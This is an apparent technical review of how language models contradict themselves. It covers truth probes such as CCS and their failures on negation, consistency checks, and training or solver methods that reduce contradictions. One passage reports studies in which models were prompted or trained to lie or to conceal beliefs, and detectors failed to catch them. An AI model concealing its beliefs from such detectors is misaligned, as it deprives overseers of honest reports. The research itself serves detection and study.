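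| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this loss always favours extreme values, even if the model is unsure. The values therefore do not measure the model's confidence. The loss also does not determine whether a high value means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so a probe could not score below 50%.

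Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their preference for one answer. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' answers.

The best evidence that a model has a settled answer behind its outputs comes from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS, which reads answers from the model's internal activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

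### How a probe can be consistent without tracking truth

A probe can reach a loss of zero by giving 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one. If half the sentences are true, it is right half the time. Levinstein and Herrmann found almost this result when they applied CCS to LLaMA 30B, using pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". In the fourth-last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average value of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012. Its loss was 0.003, but its accuracy was 56.8%.

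Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, and with a linear probe it almost certainly would have. But the probe in this experiment had an extra layer, so it could detect the negation in other ways. Levinstein and Herrmann report that accuracy stayed between 50% and 57% across the variants they tried.

Removing every trace of "not" would still leave other properties that satisfy the loss. Suppose a probe gives 1 to whichever sentence in a pair most people believe. Its values for "Napoleon was unusually short" and the negation add up to 1, yet it favours the false sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann make the point generally. For any sentence x and any property P, such as being widely believed,

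Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1

so a probe that tracks "true and widely believed" can be as coherent as one that tracks truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same risk in terms of activations. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent one is not necessarily knowledge.

CCS also assumes that the model has an answer, because its loss rewards a clear verdict on every question. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on 16 models with statements that were true, false or neither. Probes that could only choose between true and false often confidently classified the "neither" statements as one or the other. A clear value from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has a belief.

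### Truth and polarity

Probes trained on correct labels still have trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on affirmative statements about several topics and tested them on scientific facts. In the last layer, accuracy was 82.6% on affirmative facts and 40.8% on negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6% when the training data included their affirmative versions and 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

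Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions in the activations. They approximate the activations for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true affirmative statements lie ahead of false ones, but false negated statements lie ahead of true ones.

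| Statement | Position along t_G | Position along t_P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Bhopal is in Peru (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bhopal is not in Peru (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bhopal is not in India (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two directions, so it learns their sum. In the table, the sum identifies true affirmative statements but is 0 for every negated one. In general, the gap between true and false negated statements along the sum is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones, which would explain an accuracy below 50%.

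"Bhopal is in India" and "Bhopal is not in India" have the same position along t_P, so this position seems to reflect whether the city and the country belong together. This position differs from the negation signal that Yoon and colleagues found, which seems to encode that an answer should change.

Bürger and colleagues trained their method on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and it classified 93.9% of statements on new topics correctly in LLaMA3-8B. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the same data did about as well, at 94.6%, and CCS reached 84.8%. The new method did better than both on 104 replies from role-playing scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent hides a termite problem. It correctly classified 94% of the replies as lies or truthful, compared with 79% for the linear classifier and 73% for CCS.

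These results answer the objection that no single direction can work for both affirmative and negated statements. They don't show that the model uses this direction when it answers, because Bürger and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changed the answers. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts.

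### Tests of truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes in eight Llama models on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. The trend is clear, but the bar for success was low. A probe succeeded if its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, was over 0.5.

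Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models and not in the probes. That doesn't follow, because Bürger and colleagues found a direction that worked for both affirmative and negated statements in a model where a probe trained only on affirmative statements failed. But Bao and colleagues give good evidence that probes don't create the truth signal. On a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, AUROC for statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, while on the trained model it was 1.0.

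The result also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. One explanation is that the model first computes whether a city and a country match and only later combines this with the "not".

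In the two base models from *Represented but misread*, a probe trained on simple statements also got the negated ones backwards. Its separation of true from false negated statements was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, where 0 means no separation and a negative value means it is reversed. After fine-tuning, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. The base models' habit of answering "False" may have a related cause, but the researchers did not test whether individual answers followed the probe's direction.

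Rewording can disrupt probes as well as answers. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that superficial changes to the text made truth probes less accurate across several probe types, model families and datasets. This weakens the idea that a stable belief always lies behind unstable outputs. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that a probe can fail even when the truth is recoverable from the activations, if the probe's training data did not distinguish the truth from the answer that the context prescribed.

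Two studies of lying test whether probes follow a model's beliefs when these differ from what it writes. In one, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), three models played characters who deny established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes tested did not reliably flag the falsehoods in the models' 8,916 responses. A probe may follow what the character believes, which is a problem for the idea that a model has one settled answer.

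In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold beliefs that they conceal. Detectors based on activations or word probabilities worked much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

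### Finding errors without an answer key

Contradictions can reveal errors even when nobody can establish what a model believes. Fluri and colleagues looked for such errors in chess, forecasting and law. In one position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Black played the move Leela recommended, the estimate fell to 0%. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate, so Leela's first evaluation was wrong.

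Fluri and colleagues tested forecasting with questions about events that nobody could yet check. The table shows how often each model's violation score exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Every wording gets the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
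| Monotonicity | The 100-metre world record never gets slower over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Asking the identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as rewording it, so randomness explains only a small part of the paraphrase result.

GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, which Fluri and colleagues attribute to the complexity of that check. The scoring may also contribute. The score is the square root of the difference between P(A)P(B|A) and P(B)P(A|B), so a difference of 0.04 is enough to reach the threshold of 0.2. Suppose a model gives P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.4 and 0.6 for each conditional probability. The products are 0.30 and 0.24, and the score is √0.06, or about 0.24. A difference of 0.06 would pass the negation check, where the probabilities themselves must be off by more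 than 0.2 to count as a violation.

People often disagree about the right legal decision, but some pairs of decisions are clearly inconsistent. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail but granted it when the suspect had a worse criminal record. They also tested a BERT model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact of the case rarely changed the model's verdict. Paraphrasing the fact it weighted most changed half of its "no violation" verdicts and 7% of its "violation" verdicts.

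Contradictions can also give an early indication of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), forecasting systems' results on some consistency checks correlated strongly with their Brier score, the average squared difference between a system's probabilities and the actual outcomes. A developer could use these checks to compare forecasters before the events take place, although the correlation may not hold for a system trained to pass them.

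Passing every check does not show that a model is right. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and Bayes' rule checks perfectly, but it is as uninformative as the baseline that gives everyone the same birthplace. Similarly, an engine that called every chess position a draw would never change its evaluation when the board was rotated. Less obviously, a model's answers can be consistent but wrong because they all follow from the same false assumption.

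The checks also cover only the cases someone tries. In 0.01% of random chess positions, a stronger version of Leela changed its evaluation by more than 0.75 when the board was rotated or mirrored. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm to search for inconsistent positions, the share rose to 0.09%.

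## Training and inference methods that reduce contradictions

Ordinary training scores each example separately. When a model learns natural language inference (NLI), its loss (the number that training is designed to reduce) is −log y for each labelled pair of sentences, where y is the probability the model gives the correct label. The reversed pair is usually not in the data, so the model's label for it has no effect on the loss. To train for consistency, developers have to connect related examples. Alternatively, they can leave the model unchanged and correct its answers afterwards.

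ALiT targets only failures on negated questions, the identity bridge only those on reversed facts, and REPAIR only those of judges. A more general approach turns a logical rule into a training loss.

### From a rule to a loss

Li and colleagues replace "true" and "false" with probabilities. If A has probability a and B has probability b, "A and B" becomes a × b, and "if A, then B" becomes b/a, capped at 1.

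The symmetry rule for contradictions combines two implications, one in each direction. If c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities of "contradiction" in the two orders, the loss is the negative logarithm of the rule's value:

L = −log [min(1, c₂/c₁) × min(1, c₁/c₂)] = |log c₁ − log c₂|

Suppose a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other. The first implication has a value of 0.25 and the second a value of 1, so the loss is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. The loss falls to zero if both probabilities become 0.8 or both become 0.2, so it can't show which label is right. It also depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, so 0.04 and 0.01 give the same loss of 1.39, even though the model predicts contradiction in neither order.

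The same conversion gives the usual loss, −log y, for a labelled example. Li and colleagues sum the losses, with a weight for each rule. They first fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI as usual, then fine-tuned it again with the rules. The first row of the table is a control that they fine-tuned twice without the rules. Each later row adds more unlabelled material to the row above.

| Second round of training | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, MultiNLI | Symmetry violations: global, conditional | Transitivity violations: global, conditional |
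|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only | 90.3% | 84.0% | 19.3%, 59.7% | 4.5%, 15.2% |
| Plus the same pairs swapped | 90.3% | 84.1% | 6.2%, 28.1% | 3.0%, 11.6% |
| Plus 100,000 caption pairs | 90.5% | 84.3% | 1.4%, 26.8% | 1.3%, 6.3% |
| Plus 100,000 caption triples | 90.2% | 84.2% | 1.1%, 25.5% | 0.6%, 4.2% |

Training on the rules sharply reduced violations and hardly changed accuracy. Even with only 1% of the labels, a model trained on the rules had a conditional symmetry violation rate of 34.0%, well below that of the control trained on all the labels. But its accuracy on SNLI was only 80.6%, so the rules did not make up for the missing labels.

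Much of the improvement comes from the model labelling fewer pairs as contradictions. In one published run, BERT labelled 26,803 of 100,000 caption pairs a contradiction in at least one order before the extra training, and 5,327 afterwards. That drop alone would have cut the global rate from 16% to about 3%, even if swapping the captions had remained just as likely to change the model's label. For the rule that an entailment followed by a contradiction must give a contradiction, the global rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, but the conditional rate fell by only about three percentage points.

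Li and colleagues expected more neutral labels, because random captions seldom entail or contradict each other. Many of the new labels may well be right. But the captions have no correct labels to check against, so the experiment can't show how many real contradictions the model relabeled as neutral.

### Pulling two wordings together

For paraphrases, a tester would like the model's top answers to be identical. This makes a poor loss, because a small change in the model's weights usually leaves the top answer as it was and so gives training no direction to follow. Elazar and colleagues instead compare the full probability distributions Q and R that two wordings produce:

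L = Σ Q log(Q/R) + Σ R log(R/Q)

If the model gives "NBC" a probability of 0.8 and "ABC" 0.2 under one wording, and the reverse under the other, the loss is about 1.66. The loss is zero whenever the two distributions match, even if both give the wrong network the higher probability.

They added this loss to BERT-base's usual fill-in-the-blank training, using ParaRel's patterns for only three relations: a work's original language, a programme's original network, and what something is named after. The table gives the results on 25 relations not used in this training.

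| Extra training | Correct on the original pattern | Pairs with the same answer | Correct on every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Filling blanks only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| Both | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |

The gains carried over to new relations, although nearly half of the gain in agreement came from additional training on filling blanks. With the consistency loss alone, the model's answers agreed far more often, but it lost most of its knowledge and did worse than always giving the most common answer, which is right 24.4% of the time on these relations. The benefit also didn't extend to reading comprehension, where Elazar and colleagues found that the improved model, once fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage, did no better on paraphrased questions than an ordinary BERT.

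### Adding questions that follow from known answers

Developers can also apply the rules to the training data before training starts. In *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) generated new questions whose answers follow from existing ones. For example, if the sun appears larger from Mercury than from Earth, it appears smaller from Earth than from Mercury. They call such pairs symmetric, but the rule is closer to negation, since the opposite question must get the opposite answer. They also joined causal links, so that if a tsunami makes wood more moist and moist wood weathers more, a tsunami leads to more weathering.

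They trained RoBERTa on the enlarged data, with and without a consistency loss similar to Li and colleagues'. Each cell gives the score, then the share of examples that broke a rule. The score is accuracy for the first two datasets and a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words for HotpotQA.

| Dataset | Original data | New questions added | New questions and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
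| WIQA (causes and effects) | 77.5%, 12.0% | 78.3%, 6.0% | 78.5%, 5.8% |
| QuaRel (comparisons) | 80.0%, 19.2% | 84.7%, 13.3% | 85.0%, 10.3% |
| HotpotQA (comparisons) | 75.5%, 65.2% | 78.0%, 6.3% | 76.9%, 7.2% |

The new questions accounted for most of the reduction in violations. On WIQA, the loss without them reduced violations only from 12.0% to 11.4%. The method helped most when labelled data was scarce. With a fifth of QuaRel's training questions, it raised accuracy from 56.4% to 70.9%.

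HotpotQA's training data contained no pairs of opposite questions, which probably explains the large drop on that dataset. The original model often gave the same answer to "Which one is owned by Time Inc?" and "Which one is not owned by Time Inc?" About 3,500 new examples were enough to correct this, but a model can learn to switch its answer in such templates without handling "not" correctly elsewhere.

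As a control, Asai and Hajishirzi replaced words with synonyms instead of applying logical rules. They report no notable improvement, which is true of WIQA. On QuaRel, however, the synonyms cut violations from 19.2% to 14.5%, almost as much as the logical questions did, so extra data of any kind may explain much of the gain there.

Rules can also generate wrong labels when causal links do not form a valid chain, as in the earlier example of rain, plants and erosion. A program that joined those links would teach the model that more rain reduces erosion.

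### Repairing answers with a constraint solver

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores a model's yes/no answers and its confidence in each, without changing the model itself. A program called a constraint solver then uses a list of weighted rules to look for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. Changing an answer adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it (after scaling), and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight.

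In one real case, the model said that a pine is a plant and also a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence was 0.9 for "plant", 0.9 for "tree" and 0.7 for "vertebrate". One rule, with a weight of 1.0, says that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate. Another, with a weight of 0.8, says that every tree is a plant. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answers changed to "no" | Cost of changes | Cost of broken rules | Total |
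|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vertebrate | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Plant | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Plant and tree | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The solver correctly changes the "vertebrate" answer. But if the model had never been asked about trees and its confidence in "plant" was only 0.6, the repair with the lowest penalty would be to mark "a pine is a plant" as false, which would make the answers consistent but both wrong.

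Kassner and colleagues tested the method on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. The model, Macaw, accepted about 98% of the true facts, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. The solver raised Macaw's F1 score, which is high only if a model accepts most true statements and few false ones, from 69.3% to 85.8%, and brought consistency to about 95%.

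These conditions favoured the solver. Many of the rules prevent something from belonging to two categories at once, which helps correct a model that answers yes too often. The researchers also labelled only some of the facts by hand and derived the rest from the same rules the solver used. The gain could be smaller on facts that were labelled independently.

Adding the model's earlier answers to the prompt also helped. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that swallows are not fish. This method raised F1 to 79.5% alone and to 86.6% with the solver. It can also spread errors, as when the prompt included "A poodle is not a mammal" and the model answered that a poodle is not a dog.

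BeliefBank needs a list of rules for its subject. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) introduced ConCoRD, which instead uses an NLI model to estimate which answers entail or contradict each other, then chooses answers that are consistent with each other. ConCoRD improved results on questions about text and images without fine-tuning. However, NLI models contradict themselves too, and a wrong label from one can make ConCoRD change a correct answer.

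### Training on the solver's rules

A solver has to run each time the model answers a group of questions, and it ensures consistency only within that group. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, use the rules during training instead. Their method minimises the semantic loss, which *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defined as

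L = −log S

S is the probability that a rule holds, calculated by weighted model counting. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to both a statement and its negation, S is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. Lowering the negation's probability to 0.1 raises S to 0.82 and cuts the loss to 0.20.

An advantage of counting combinations over Li and colleagues' method is that logically equivalent versions of a rule get the same loss. For example, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B". When A and B each have a probability of 0.8, Li and colleagues' conversion gives the first version a value of 1 and the second 0.84, while counting combinations gives both 0.84.

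Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on BeliefBank's facts and rules. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on a set of test facts. The training data included these facts for the model trained only on facts, but not for the models trained on rules. The average covers six measures, including the three shown. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

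| Model and training | Facts (F1) | Negation | Implication | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no extra training | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 52.3 |
| The same, reasoning step by step | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, no extra training | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 44.9 |
| 7B, trained on facts only | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 116.9 |
| 7B, negation rule | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 62.2 |
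| 7B, implication rule | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 67.2 |
| 7B, both rules | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 62.2 |

With both rules, the small model was more consistent on average than one ten times its size. Perplexity rose by about a fifth, though Calanzone and colleagues say the training did not harm fluency. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity stayed the same while the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.78.

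The model trained only on facts had the lowest average, even though its training included the test facts. In a related experiment with Macaw, where about 90% of the statements were false, Calanzone and colleagues found that this kind of training made the model call most statements false.

A rule can teach a model facts for which it has no labels. Suppose the data states that a daffodil is a flower and that flowers are mortal. Once the first fact is fixed as true, only one combination satisfies the rule, and the loss becomes

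−log P(flower) − log P(mortal)

This is the ordinary loss for two labelled facts. The label for "mortal" comes from the rule, since training on the first fact alone does not provide it.

However, the loss treats answers as independent, which can bias what the model learns. It also covers only short answers such as yes or no, because the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable for longer texts. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) handles longer texts by applying a rule only to texts close to one the model has generated. This made GPT-2's output less toxic, which is a different goal from making its answers agree.

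### Why a rule can be a weak learning signal

Richardson and colleagues give a reason for caution about adding rules such as "If A, then B" to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They also write next-word prediction as a rule that every word in the text must be acceptable. For a text of n words, only one of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false satisfies this rule, so it carries n bits of information. "If A, then B" carries only 0.415 bits, because three of the four combinations satisfy it.

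When a model satisfies a rule at least as well as the chance baseline, there is a proven limit on how much the semantic loss can amplify the learning signal. The limit depends on the rule, and is a factor of about 1.33 for an implication and more than a million for a text of 20 words.

The factor of a million greatly overstates the difference. If each of the 20 words has a probability of 0.5, the loss does multiply the gradient of S by 2²⁰, but changing one word's probability changes S at a rate of only 2⁻¹⁹. The resulting gradient for each word has a magnitude of 2, the same as if the model had trained on that word alone. For an implication with both probabilities at 0.5, the magnitude is 0.67 for each, a third as large, and half of the training signal goes towards lowering the probability of A instead of raising that of B.

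Richardson and colleagues conclude that rules are unlikely to be a good replacement for next-word prediction and may be more useful for finding informative training examples. They did not train any models to test this. Elazar and colleagues' result with the consistency loss alone fits the argument, since that loss contains no information about which answer is right.

### Costs, unseen rules and consistent errors

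Calanzone and colleagues compared their semantic loss with ConCoRD on the 770-million-parameter version of Macaw. Macaw's consistency under implication rose from 0.83 to 0.91 with ConCoRD and to 0.99 with the semantic loss. Its F1 on the facts rose from 0.81 to 0.91 with ConCoRD and to 0.96 with the semantic loss. Answering the test questions took 2,405 seconds after training with the loss and 3,669 seconds with ConCoRD, which also has to run an NLI model and a solver.

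The trained model had an advantage because it learned from known facts about seven plants and animals that closely resemble those in the test. Training also requires access to the model's weights, while a solver needs only answers and confidence scores, so developers can use a solver with a proprietary model that reports its probabilities. Calanzone and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the loss would affect the strongest models of 2026.

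Training on one rule sometimes improves consistency with another, but developers can't assume it will. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on swapped pairs reduced the conditional violation rate for transitivity from 15.2% to 11.6%. But Llama 2's negation score fell from 0.34 to 0.01 after training on implications alone. The model judged nearly all plain facts correctly but almost always gave the same answer to a fact and its negation. REPAIR made judges consistent about which text is worse only when their training included that question.

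Transfer to new subjects is more common but also uneven. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 on properties of six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower ones. Consistency under implication rose from 0.63 to 0.80, but consistency under reversed implications ("if not B, then not A") fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

Training on BeliefBank implications, alone or with negation, also improved consistency on chains of scientific statements. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that accepts every statement would get a perfect score. Every statement in those chains is true, and the score counts a contradiction only when a model accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion.

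Each approach can also make a model consistently wrong. A consistency loss does not penalize two answers that share an error. A solver can change a correct answer when enough weak rules conflict with it. In BeliefBank, Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats catch mice, have tails and share other features with cats.

Rules with exceptions are a particular problem for training. Calanzone and colleagues give the example of an albatross, which can fly because it is a bird, and hope a model will extend this to similar birds. A model that extends it to penguins will be consistent with the rule but wrong. At inference, a solver can keep the correct answer about penguins if the model is confident enough in it to outweigh the rule. Training may change that confidence, and it leaves no separate record of the model's original answer that could be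 used to correct the mistake.
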